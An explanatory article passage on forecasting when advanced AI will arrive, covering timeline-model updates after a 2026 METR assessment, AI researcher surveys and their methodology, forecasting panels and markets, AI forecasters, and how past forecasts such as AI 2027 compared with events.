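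| November 2026 | 2027 (SAR) | 2027 (SAR) | 2027 (SAR) |

The milestones differ, so not all the rows are directly comparable. The timeline in *AI 2027* was earlier than any of the April 2025 medians. Astral Codex Ten suggests reading it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that events had about a one-in-five chance of moving at least that quickly.

The later dates forecast in December 2025 came more from corrections to the model than from new evidence about AI. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reversed much of the change in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, citing METR's new set of tasks, results for newly released models, a shorter estimated doubling time, and a lower threshold. Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he required from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Under plain exponential growth with his 4-month doubling time, this change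 alone brings the date forward by about six months.

In August the new uplift and revenue methods supported slightly earlier dates. Kokotajlo also moved his forecast a month earlier because events seemed to be going about 75% as fast as in *AI 2027*. The forecasters disagreed about late arrival much more than their medians suggest. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by April 2030, while Halstead's 90% date was 2050 and Lifland's was 2070. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

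### The surprise of November 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic changed the forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast. This fits METR's estimates of a rate of 2 with AI and 1.2 without it, since 2/1.2 is about 1.7. Speeding up overall progress this much requires a larger speed-up in labour, because experiments also need compute. If progress rose with the square root of labour, for instance, labour would have to be 2.9 times as productive.

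The group's model gave a speed-up that large by November a probability of less than 4%, even under Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive of those from August. One such surprise doesn't refute the model, but it favours any rival that gave the speed-up a higher probability. If a rival had given it a 30% chance, the evidence would favour that rival by a factor of at least 7.5, and someone who had been 80% confident in the group's model should drop to about 35%.

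The 1.7 in that calculation is an estimate with a wide margin of error. If AI provides 80% of the extra speed throughout, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the total acceleration gives an AI contribution of about 1.2 to 2.1. With the same share, METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers would imply about 1.3. So the surprise may come partly from measurement error and partly from an error in the model, and the AI Futures Project could not reach strong conclusions about where its model went wrong.

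It used several methods to produce new dates for the SAR:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's reported levels of research automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in research uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

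The earliest date is the hardest to trust. It comes from discarding the simulations that failed to match METR's estimate, which would be more than 96% of them for Kokotajlo's distribution. The rest match because they combine unusual parameter values, such as an AI research taste that already equals a median researcher's. If the speed-up has a cause that the model leaves out, those values are wrong and so is the date they produce. Requiring the simulations to also match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 gives later dates, since it rules out many of the runs with the steepest growth.

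### Objections and replies

Critics of the earlier forecasts mainly complained that the date depended on the assumed curve. The forecasters' own figures support this. With Kokotajlo's December 2025 settings, a plain exponential put the Automated Coder in 2034, five years later than the faster-than-exponential curve he preferred. A 4-month doubling time brought the exponential's date back to 2030. Lifland and his colleagues responded in August by giving the most weight to uplift, where they think the curve matters less and the threshold is clearer.

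But nobody measures uplift nearly as carefully as METR measures time horizons. Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the *AI 2027* team's own estimate at the time, uplift was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. The team later attributed part of the shortfall to having overestimated uplift when the scenario began. In November it concluded that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. The two comparisons don't measure exactly the same thing, but such a large swing within a year suggests that the data on uplift are still poor.

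The November dates also depend on METR's redacted report, which has gaps, including a missing analysis of bottlenecks that bears directly on whether the acceleration can continue. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who says the report "is missing too much", and reports that Cotra, who now works at METR, also wants far more concrete evidence. The AI Futures Project calls the METR report its biggest single source but says many other factors influenced it. Sarma and colleagues recommend that institutions independent of the AI companies test the assumptions of such models and compare their predictions with outcomes.

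Others accept the report but draw weaker conclusions. Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks forecasters are now correcting for having ignored earlier statements by Anthropic and OpenAI, and that some of them have overreacted. But his coverage of the report shows that the surprise was widespread. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

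The feedback loop is also in doubt. If AI were speeding up its own development more and more, progress should keep accelerating. Epoch AI compared several curves on measures of AI ability, and for the three measures that showed acceleration, two separate straight lines fitted best. That looks more like a single change to a faster but steady pace, which Epoch AI links to reasoning models. This is weak evidence against feedback, because a curve that has only begun to steepen is hard to distinguish from a single change in pace.

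Even a steady pace could lead to an early date. The AI Futures Project's straight-line extrapolation assumes no further acceleration from automation and still puts the SAR in 2027. A sceptic therefore has to dispute the recent growth rate, the starting level or the threshold. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* disputes the first two, citing task records from inside OpenAI and Google. The threshold is open to question because research taste is hard to measure. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste, but only on tasks with verifiable answers, which do not include choosing a research direction that will prove fruitful in two years.

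## Asking experts and forecasting panels

The AI Futures Project's dates come from a handful of people who work on the question full time. Surveys collect estimates from hundreds or thousands of AI researchers, who know the technology but seldom make forecasts. Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, published an early survey of 67 computer scientists in 1973. Four decades later, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported that the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by about 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. It defined HLMI as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

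AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of surveys. Its version of HLMI is more demanding because it covers every task. Respondents assume that science continues without major disruption. In a second question, they estimate when machines will be able to take over every occupation. Portfolio, a Hungarian news site, reports the HLMI dates for all four rounds, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the number of respondents.

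| Survey taken | Respondents | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | Late 2130s |
| 2022 | 738 | About 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts published the last round of its survey only in September 2026, but the respondents had not seen any of the AI systems released in 2025 or 2026 when they answered.

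### Who answers the survey

AI Impacts writes to every researcher it can reach who has published at certain leading venues. The first two rounds of its survey covered two conferences, and later rounds five conferences and a journal. According to Portfolio, the 2024 invitation went to 19,874 addresses and brought 2,052 replies, or about 10%. AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

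A low response rate does harm only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. For any average, such as the mean probability of HLMI by 2040,

error = (1 − r) × (average of those who replied − average of those who did not)

where r is the response rate. If respondents say 45% on average and everyone else would have said 35%, a 10% response rate makes the result 9 points too high. Raising the rate to 15% would reduce the error only to 8.5 points, so it matters more to keep the two groups alike.

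AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes how the project tries to get a representative sample. It tells invitees only that the survey concerns the future of AI progress, so people with strong views about AI's dangers have less reason to select themselves. It pays respondents about $50 and sends reminders to people who don't answer the first message. In 2023 women still responded at only about 66% of the average rate, but they were a tenth of the researchers invited, so even a 20-point difference in opinion would have moved the overall average by less than a point. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also replied less often, and they expected HLMI earlier, so a fully representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

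These checks cover only traits that AI Impacts can look up, so they can't show what non-respondents think. They also miss people who were never on the list. The 2024 survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts gets its names.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that 1,334 staff and 10,980 members of the public took part in August 2026. By September, the public figure had risen to 44%. Employees see AI systems before the public does, but people who already expected fast progress are also more likely to join an AI company, and many employees have a financial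 stake in its success. The comparison doesn't show how far employees differ from academic researchers, which one would need to know to correct the AI Impacts survey.

The effect of the missing staff can be bounded. Suppose they should have made up a tenth of the sample, and all of them were certain that HLMI would exist by the early 2040s. The average would then reach 50% when the other respondents' average reached 44%, since 0.9 × 44% + 0.1 × 100% is about 50%. The combined 2023 forecast rose from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, so including the missing staff would have made the 50% date roughly three to five years earlier.

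### Asking for a year or a probability

AI Impacts asks about dates in two ways and randomly assigns each respondent to one. In the fixed-probabilities version, respondents estimate, for example, how many years until the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) reaches 50%. In the fixed-years version, they estimate the chance of HLMI within, say, 20 years. The best-known survey of quantum computing specialists uses only fixed years.

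Respondents who give probabilities for fixed years tend to imply later dates than those who give years for fixed probabilities, though someone with a settled view would describe the same curve either way. Sarma and colleagues report that framing can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

It isn't clear why the two versions of the question get different answers. Asking for the year when the chance reaches 50% may suggest that the year is fairly close. People who are unsure about the next 20 years may choose a small round number such as 10% because it feels cautious. Neither version is obviously right, so AI Impacts uses both and combines the answers.

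### From three answers to a curve

Each respondent gives three pairs of numbers, each with a year and a probability. As AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes, the analysts then fit a gamma distribution to each person's answers. This gives the probability density of arrival t years from now as

f(t) = t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) · θ^k)

where k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it over time, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The analysts choose the k and θ that bring the curve closest to the three answers.

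The curve can extend far beyond the respondent's answers. For example, a respondent might give HLMI a 5% chance within 10 years, 10% within 20 and 25% within 50. A gamma curve with k = 1 and θ = 174 comes within one percentage point of all three answers, and it reaches 50% after 120 years and 90% after 400. The log-logistic, another standard curve, fits the answers just as well but reaches 50% after 130 years and 90% after about 880. Both curves also approach 100% over time, so neither can represent a belief that HLMI may never exist.

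### Combining thousands of curves

To get a single forecast, AI Impacts averages the respondents' probabilities for each year. It could instead take the median probability. The table shows the difference for three imaginary respondents.

| HLMI exists by | First | Second | Third | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 40% | 5% | 0% | 15% | 5% |
| 2040 | 75% | 25% | 2% | 34% | 25% |
| 2050 | 90% | 50% | 4% | 48% | 50% |
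| 2075 | 98% | 80% | 10% | 63% | 80% |
| 2100 | 100% | 90% | 20% | 70% | 90% |

The mean and median forecasts have 50% dates only about three years apart, but they differ a lot elsewhere. The mean gives three times the chance of HLMI by 2030 and also three times the chance that it hasn't arrived by 2100, because it keeps the extreme opinions, while the median here repeats the second respondent's view. This matters in the real data, since AI Impacts notes that individuals disagreed widely in 2023. The mean and median also differed on a 2024 question about whether AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, at 18.3% and 10% respectively.

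*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the surveys and sets out the judgement calls in both steps, including which type of curve to fit and whether to use the mean or the median. A precise date such as 2042 therefore depends on the analysts' decisions as well as on what the researchers believe.

A large sample can't remove a mistake that respondents share. If each person's error has variance s² and any two people's errors have correlation ρ, then for n people

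variance of the average's error = s²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging more forecasts reduces the error particular to each person, but not the error they share. If the correlation between people's errors is 0.3, the typical error of an average of 20 people is 58% of one person's error. With 1,580 people it is 55%. AI researchers read the same papers and see the same product launches, so their errors are probably correlated. A very large survey is mainly useful for showing how much researchers disagree.

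### Two questions, 56 years apart

In the 2024 survey, the forecast was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042 and of the automation of every occupation by 2098. Logically, the second date should be no later than the first, because occupations consist of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation takes longer because companies must also deploy the technology. Slow adoption would explain a long delay before the jobs disappear, but respondents were asked when machines will be *able* to do them, so it shouldn't affect their answers.

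The gap puzzled Grace and her colleagues in 2023 too. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes their observation that HLMI seems to imply full automation, and asks whether respondents expect society to have machines that are better at everything and then wait generations to automate fully. Few respondents can have held that view explicitly, because AI Impacts gives most questions to a random part of the sample, so largely different people answered the questions about HLMI and full automation.

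The order of the questions may explain part of the difference. In the occupation version, respondents first consider particular jobs, including one they think will be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate may well give a later date than someone who has thought about "tasks" in general. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in 2016 the median answers for automating every occupation were 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and 200 years for 90%. Respondents seem more likely to have chosen such round numbers to mean "very far away" than to have calculated them.

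The 56-year gap is about three times as large as the change in the HLMI date over the whole series, from 2061 to 2042, so it would be a mistake to treat either date as what AI researchers think. Changes between rounds are better evidence because the wording has stayed almost the same. Both dates have moved earlier since 2022, but the largest change, between 2022 and 2023, came when AI Impacts also expanded from two venues to six, so the two samples differ.

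Wording can also affect answers in ways that comparing versions of a question won't reveal. AI Impacts asked about extinction in several ways in 2023 and always got a median of 5% or 10%. But Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports an objection from Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, that asking the question at all promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. Every version mentions extinction, so comparing them can't test his objection. Grace says the survey's forecasts are rough estimates. She defends collecting them because policy relies on guesses about the future anyway, and the guesses of many informed people are often better than unstated ones.

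### Panels that keep score

AI Impacts doesn't score individual respondents, so it can't give more weight to people who have been right before. Some panels do track respondents' accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks specific questions about AI to experts, the public and superforecasters, who are people with top records in scored forecasting tournaments. FRI then measures the accuracy of their answers over time, according to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr carried in Greek.

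LEAP asks about outcomes that people can check within a few years. For example, experts expect generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, while the public's median forecast is 10%. According to Portfolio, the public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of LEAP's questions, but the median expert expected far less than the heads of the leading AI companies. The outcomes will eventually show which group was closer on these questions, but not whose forecast of AGI's arrival is right.

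On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, anyone can enter a probability or a range of dates and earn points for accuracy. The site combines the entries into a community forecast. Participants can revise their answers at any time, so the forecast can reflect news within hours, while a survey may be out of date before it is published.

In prediction markets, people bet money on future events. A contract might pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents suggests that traders put the chance at about 30%. Someone who thinks the chance is higher can profit by buying, which pushes the price up. Prices are much less reliable for distant events because traders have to tie up their money. If they could earn 4% a year elsewhere, a contract on something certain to happen in 2050 would be worth only about 39 cents in 2026, which a reader could mistake for a 39% chance.

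Astral Codex Ten complains that prediction markets and Metaculus cover only a small selection of general-interest questions and can settle them in frustrating ways.

### Why the AGI dates don't belong on one axis

The table compares recent forecasts from the panels with those from the AI Impacts survey. The LEAP forecasts are from April and May 2026, and the Metaculus forecasts are from late July 2026.

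| Forecast | What has to happen | Condition | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, HLMI | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | No major disruption to science | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, every occupation | Machines are able to take over every occupation | No major disruption to science | 2098 |
| LEAP experts, AGI | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | AGI arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
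| LEAP superforecasters, AGI | Same as above | AGI arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | One system passes a set of tests in conversation, language puzzles, school mathematics and a video game | None | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general AI | One system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | None | October 2032 |

The LEAP dates are conditional medians, which assume that AGI arrives this century. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. A single forecaster who gave that 80% chance and a conditional median of 2050 would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80%, or 40%. That forecaster's unconditional median would be later than 2050, at the date when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 0.625 × 80% is 50%.

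The definitions explain some of the differences, since the tests on Metaculus are easier substitutes for general intelligence and developers can aim to pass them. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 Cybernews survey in which 22% of 103 researchers said that AGI already existed. The survey defined AGI as a system that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. The sample is too small to support strong conclusions about the profession. Under HLMI's definition, the claim that AGI already exists would be hard to defend, since no machine does every physical job.

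Definitions can't explain all the differences between these forecasts. HLMI includes physical work and LEAP's AGI doesn't, so LEAP's milestone should come first. But its median is eight years later, even though it excludes the possibility that AGI arrives after 2100. The Metaculus question with a robotics test has a much earlier date than either. These comparisons point to real disagreement between the groups or to effects of the question format, and the published dates aren't enough to distinguish the two. Plotting the dates on one axis would hide this, and averaging them would be worse because they refer to different events.

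Sarma and colleagues think the direction of change is a stronger signal, because surveys, forecasting platforms and models of computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. In early 2026, prediction markets had central estimates in the 2030s. This agreement is weaker evidence if the groups copy each other, and Metaculus forecasters can read the surveys and timeline models.

### AI systems as forecasters

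AI systems now match or beat top human forecasters on ordinary forecasting questions, according to Astral Codex Ten. It cites ForecastBench, a test on questions whose answers don't exist yet, and the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition. The best results come mainly from start-ups such as FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen, which build forecasting software around a language model. General-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind.

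A team of superforecasters might charge thousands of dollars and take weeks to answer a question. An AI system can answer many questions cheaply, including obscure ones that no prediction market covers. But the results so far are mostly for questions that settle soon, and policymakers often want longer-range forecasts.

People consulting a panel may want a conditional forecast, such as the chance of a recession if the opposition wins an election. Conditional forecasts are harder to score. If the opposition loses, nobody learns whether the forecast was right, and a prediction market has to refund its traders. About a year ago, FRI tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The specialists who spoke to Astral Codex Ten expected gradual improvement and thought that AI systems were still behind top superforecasters.

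Even a correct conditional forecast may not show what a decision would cause. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the economy is weak, and the opposition wins 70% of the time in a weak economy but only 30% of the time in a strong one. Suppose also that a recession follows in 60% of weak economies and 10% of strong ones, whoever wins. The chance of a recession is then 40% if the opposition wins and 21% if it loses, even though the winner has no effect on it. The two figures differ because a weak economy makes both a recession and an opposition victory more likely.

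A forecaster can control for the economy by comparing the two election results within each type of economy. Real elections have many such background factors, and ten factors with two values each make 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel. An AI system could work through them all. At least one company tries something similar, though Astral Codex Ten reports no known study that shows how well it works. FRI is testing causal forecasts with Freeciv, an open-source strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to measure the effect that the AI system was supposed to predict. It is not yet known whether skill at predicting a game carries over to predicting an economy.

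AI forecasting systems may have particular trouble predicting AI progress, because human and AI forecasters have both tended to underestimate it. According to FRI's specialists, when a system is asked to assume that a group with very early dates is right and forecast what follows, it raises its numbers on every question about AI instead of working out the implications.

Long-range forecasts are the hardest to test. Researchers could train a model only on text from before some past date and ask it to forecast the decades that followed. They would have to keep later information out of the training text, since even a small leak could make the model's forecasts look better than they are. Without such an experiment, the long-range skill of AI systems remains untested.

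Another approach is to look for smaller events that might provide evidence about larger ones. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project whose contributors include the psychologist and forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. AI systems forecast harm from AI at different scales, from a thousand deaths to the death of a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance of the largest disaster at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Observers can check the forecasts of smaller losses much sooner. But a system that predicts small accidents well could still be wrong about a catastrophe if it would happen in a different way.

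Better forecasters also can't make up for a badly chosen question. Harford retells a story from Kees van der Heijden's 1996 book on scenarios, about planners at a large mainframe manufacturer. They carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power in millions of instructions per second, but gave little thought to what kind of machine would provide it. Even if their forecast had been exactly right, the company would not have learned from it that much of the demand would go to laptops and game consoles.

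## How AI forecasts have compared with events

Most early forecasts about AI gave a date but no probability, so nobody can check their calibration. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. A year earlier, a theorem-proving program had proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. If that theorem counts as important, both predictions came true after about 40 years. In 1965 Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, but they still can't.

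### A collection of early predictions

Simon's forecasts are famous partly because they failed, so they don't show how well forecasters did in general. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a broader sample, a database of 257 predictions made since 1950. Ninety-five gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year.

The predicted dates for human-level AI often differed by 50 years. Armstrong and Sotala attributed 62 of the predictions to experts, and 34% of those put its arrival 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The share was 39% among the 33 predictions attributed to non-experts. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting when human-level AI would arrive.

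The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a spreadsheet mistake. Katja Grace explained in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* that the column used to identify experts recorded how each person had reached the prediction. "Expert authority" seems to have meant that the prediction relied on an expert's unexplained judgement. AI researchers who gave reasons therefore counted as non-experts, and Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the finding was an error.

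Armstrong then sorted the predictions by profession:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, although the numbers are small. People who worked on AGI expected it soonest, perhaps because they knew more or because optimists choose that work.

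The data have other problems. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version with only 65 of the 95 predictions. Its average predicted date is 2046 instead of 2040, while the median is still 2030. The original also seems to count Donald Michie's 1973 survey of 67 computer scientists as one prediction. Most of those scientists did not expect human-level AI by 2014, so the database makes researchers of that period look more optimistic than they were.

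Armstrong and Sotala also give a reason, independent of the spreadsheet, to doubt predictions of when human-level AI will arrive. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right, and people who predict the arrival of human-level AI get no such feedback. Forecasters who predict next year's test scores do get it, and they have made many such forecasts since 2021.

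### Test scores from 2021 to 2025

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, paid for a forecasting contest on four benchmarks. The best score at the time on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, was 6.9%. Forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022 and about 52% by June 2025, and Steinhardt thought the 2025 figure was surprisingly high. Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% at the end of June 2022, almost three years earlier than forecast. Forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, predicting 57% when the actual score was 67.5%, but overestimated progress on making image classifiers resistant to deliberately misleading inputs.

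The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had a similar result. It collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and subject specialists in 2022. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities they gave to what later happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
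| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times as much probability as the other group did. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts by a factor of about 65. But all four depended on language models improving faster than expected, so they are closer to one surprise than four, and the evidence for the experts is much weaker. Across all 38 settled questions, including those on climate and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate.

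Two AI safety researchers also bet on the olympiad. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI gold medal by 2025 at 8%, and the chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at 4%. Eliezer Yudkowsky had said at least 16% for the olympiad challenge. In July 2025 a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini solved every problem except the hardest of the six and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the gold threshold.

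AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists the IMO gold medal as a hit for Yudkowsky. He did better than Christiano, but if he put the probability at 16%, he also thought a gold medal was unlikely, and the result favours his forecast over Christiano's by only a factor of two. The medal may also have been a smaller advance than the forecasts suggest. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* notes that Gemini 2.5 Pro, already on sale at the time, could solve one medium-difficulty problem from the same contest when allowed four attempts, and came fairly close on two others.

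### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Forecasters did much better in a survey that the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran around the start of 2025. Its 421 respondents were mostly early in their careers, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the outcomes. Revenue is annualised, meaning the current rate of income is scaled up to a year.

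| Question | At the time | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
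| Americans who call computers or technology the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, perhaps partly because of flaws in the test. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of its 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59%, or about 82 problems, had faulty checks that reject correct solutions. Those problems make up about 16% of the whole test, so a model that solved everything correctly without having seen the expected answers might score only about 84%. The forecasters may have predicted coding ability correctly but overestimated how high a score the test would allow.

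Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models, giving 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for models acting autonomously. OpenAI raised all three, so the forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Three related questions are too few to judge the respondents' forecasting ability, but the low figure for weapons suggests that they underestimated how much models could help non-experts.

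The experts and superforecasters in LEAP were further off. Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and later compared its forecasts, including his own, with events. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives these results:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
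| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

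Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel on both tests, but his forecasts were still far too low. He had not expected FrontierMath to pass 90% until about 2030. The panel did worse than the AI Digest's respondents, who had forecast 40% for the end of 2025, even though it made its forecasts at least half a year later and had more information. The AI Digest attracted people who already expected fast progress, which made their forecasts more accurate because progress was fast that year, but would have made them less accurate in a slow year.

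Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, so he chose values between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise in a score from 2% to 4% as small, although in relative terms it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%.

Plotting the logarithm of the odds corrects the second mistake but not the first. The best FrontierMath score was 2% in early December 2024 and 24% later that month, after OpenAI announced o3. A straight line in log-odds from 2% to the end-of-2025 score of 40.7% predicts about 90% for September 2026, while a line from 24% predicts about 55%. At the end of 2025, a forecaster could not have told from the scores which starting point to use.

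Some of the jump to 94% may also have come from changes to the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Errors in the answers would have lowered earlier scores.

Todd's review is limited evidence about forecasters in general because he chose the questions, and many concern mathematics and coding, where progress was fastest. Two of his five formal forecasts were wrong, both because he expected slower progress than occurred, and his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies at the end of 2026 may still prove too high. He thinks AI company leaders were the only large group to be too optimistic, and that someone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well.

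### An unsolved mathematical problem

In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute set a $1 million prize for each of these problems. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of reaching this milestone by December 2027.

In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth under the equations that describe how fluids move. Todd wrote in October that nobody had formally validated the result and that doing so could take several years. The Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians before it awards a prize, so a correct proof would not earn one before late 2028.

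The claims related to the Riemann hypothesis are weaker. The hypothesis is that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, lie on one line. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that OpenAI's October collection includes a result about a region where the function has no zeros. Such a result can narrow down where the zeros might be but does not prove the hypothesis. Many of the 722 manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and OpenAI warns that the rest could contain errors. Even with a Lean proof, people have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

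If the Navier–Stokes proof holds, the median forecast was about 28 years too late. The milestone might have been reached even if the proof fails, because the survey named the Millennium problems only as examples. Todd counts hundreds of other important problems solved by October, though how many were long-standing enough to qualify is a matter of judgement.

Researchers haven't always been too cautious, despite the survey's poor result on mathematics. AI Impacts' 2016 survey collected forecasts for 32 milestones, and several years later Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged them "just right" overall. Some errors cancelled out because they were in opposite directions. Respondents expected AI to write good high-school essays in about 2026, but it could by 2023. They also expected AI to beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds within about three years and to fold laundry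 within six, but both took longer.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* contained enough numbers for its authors to grade it, and they first did so in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each prediction, they estimated how fast events had moved compared with the scenario. For example, the scenario had the leading AI company worth $500 billion by June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, about six months after publication, so its value grew at roughly a third of the predicted pace.

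The authors estimated that events had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace overall. Revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion, and growth in compute was mostly on schedule. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was much slower. The scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, and the best real score was 74.5%, although the test may have a ceiling near 84%.

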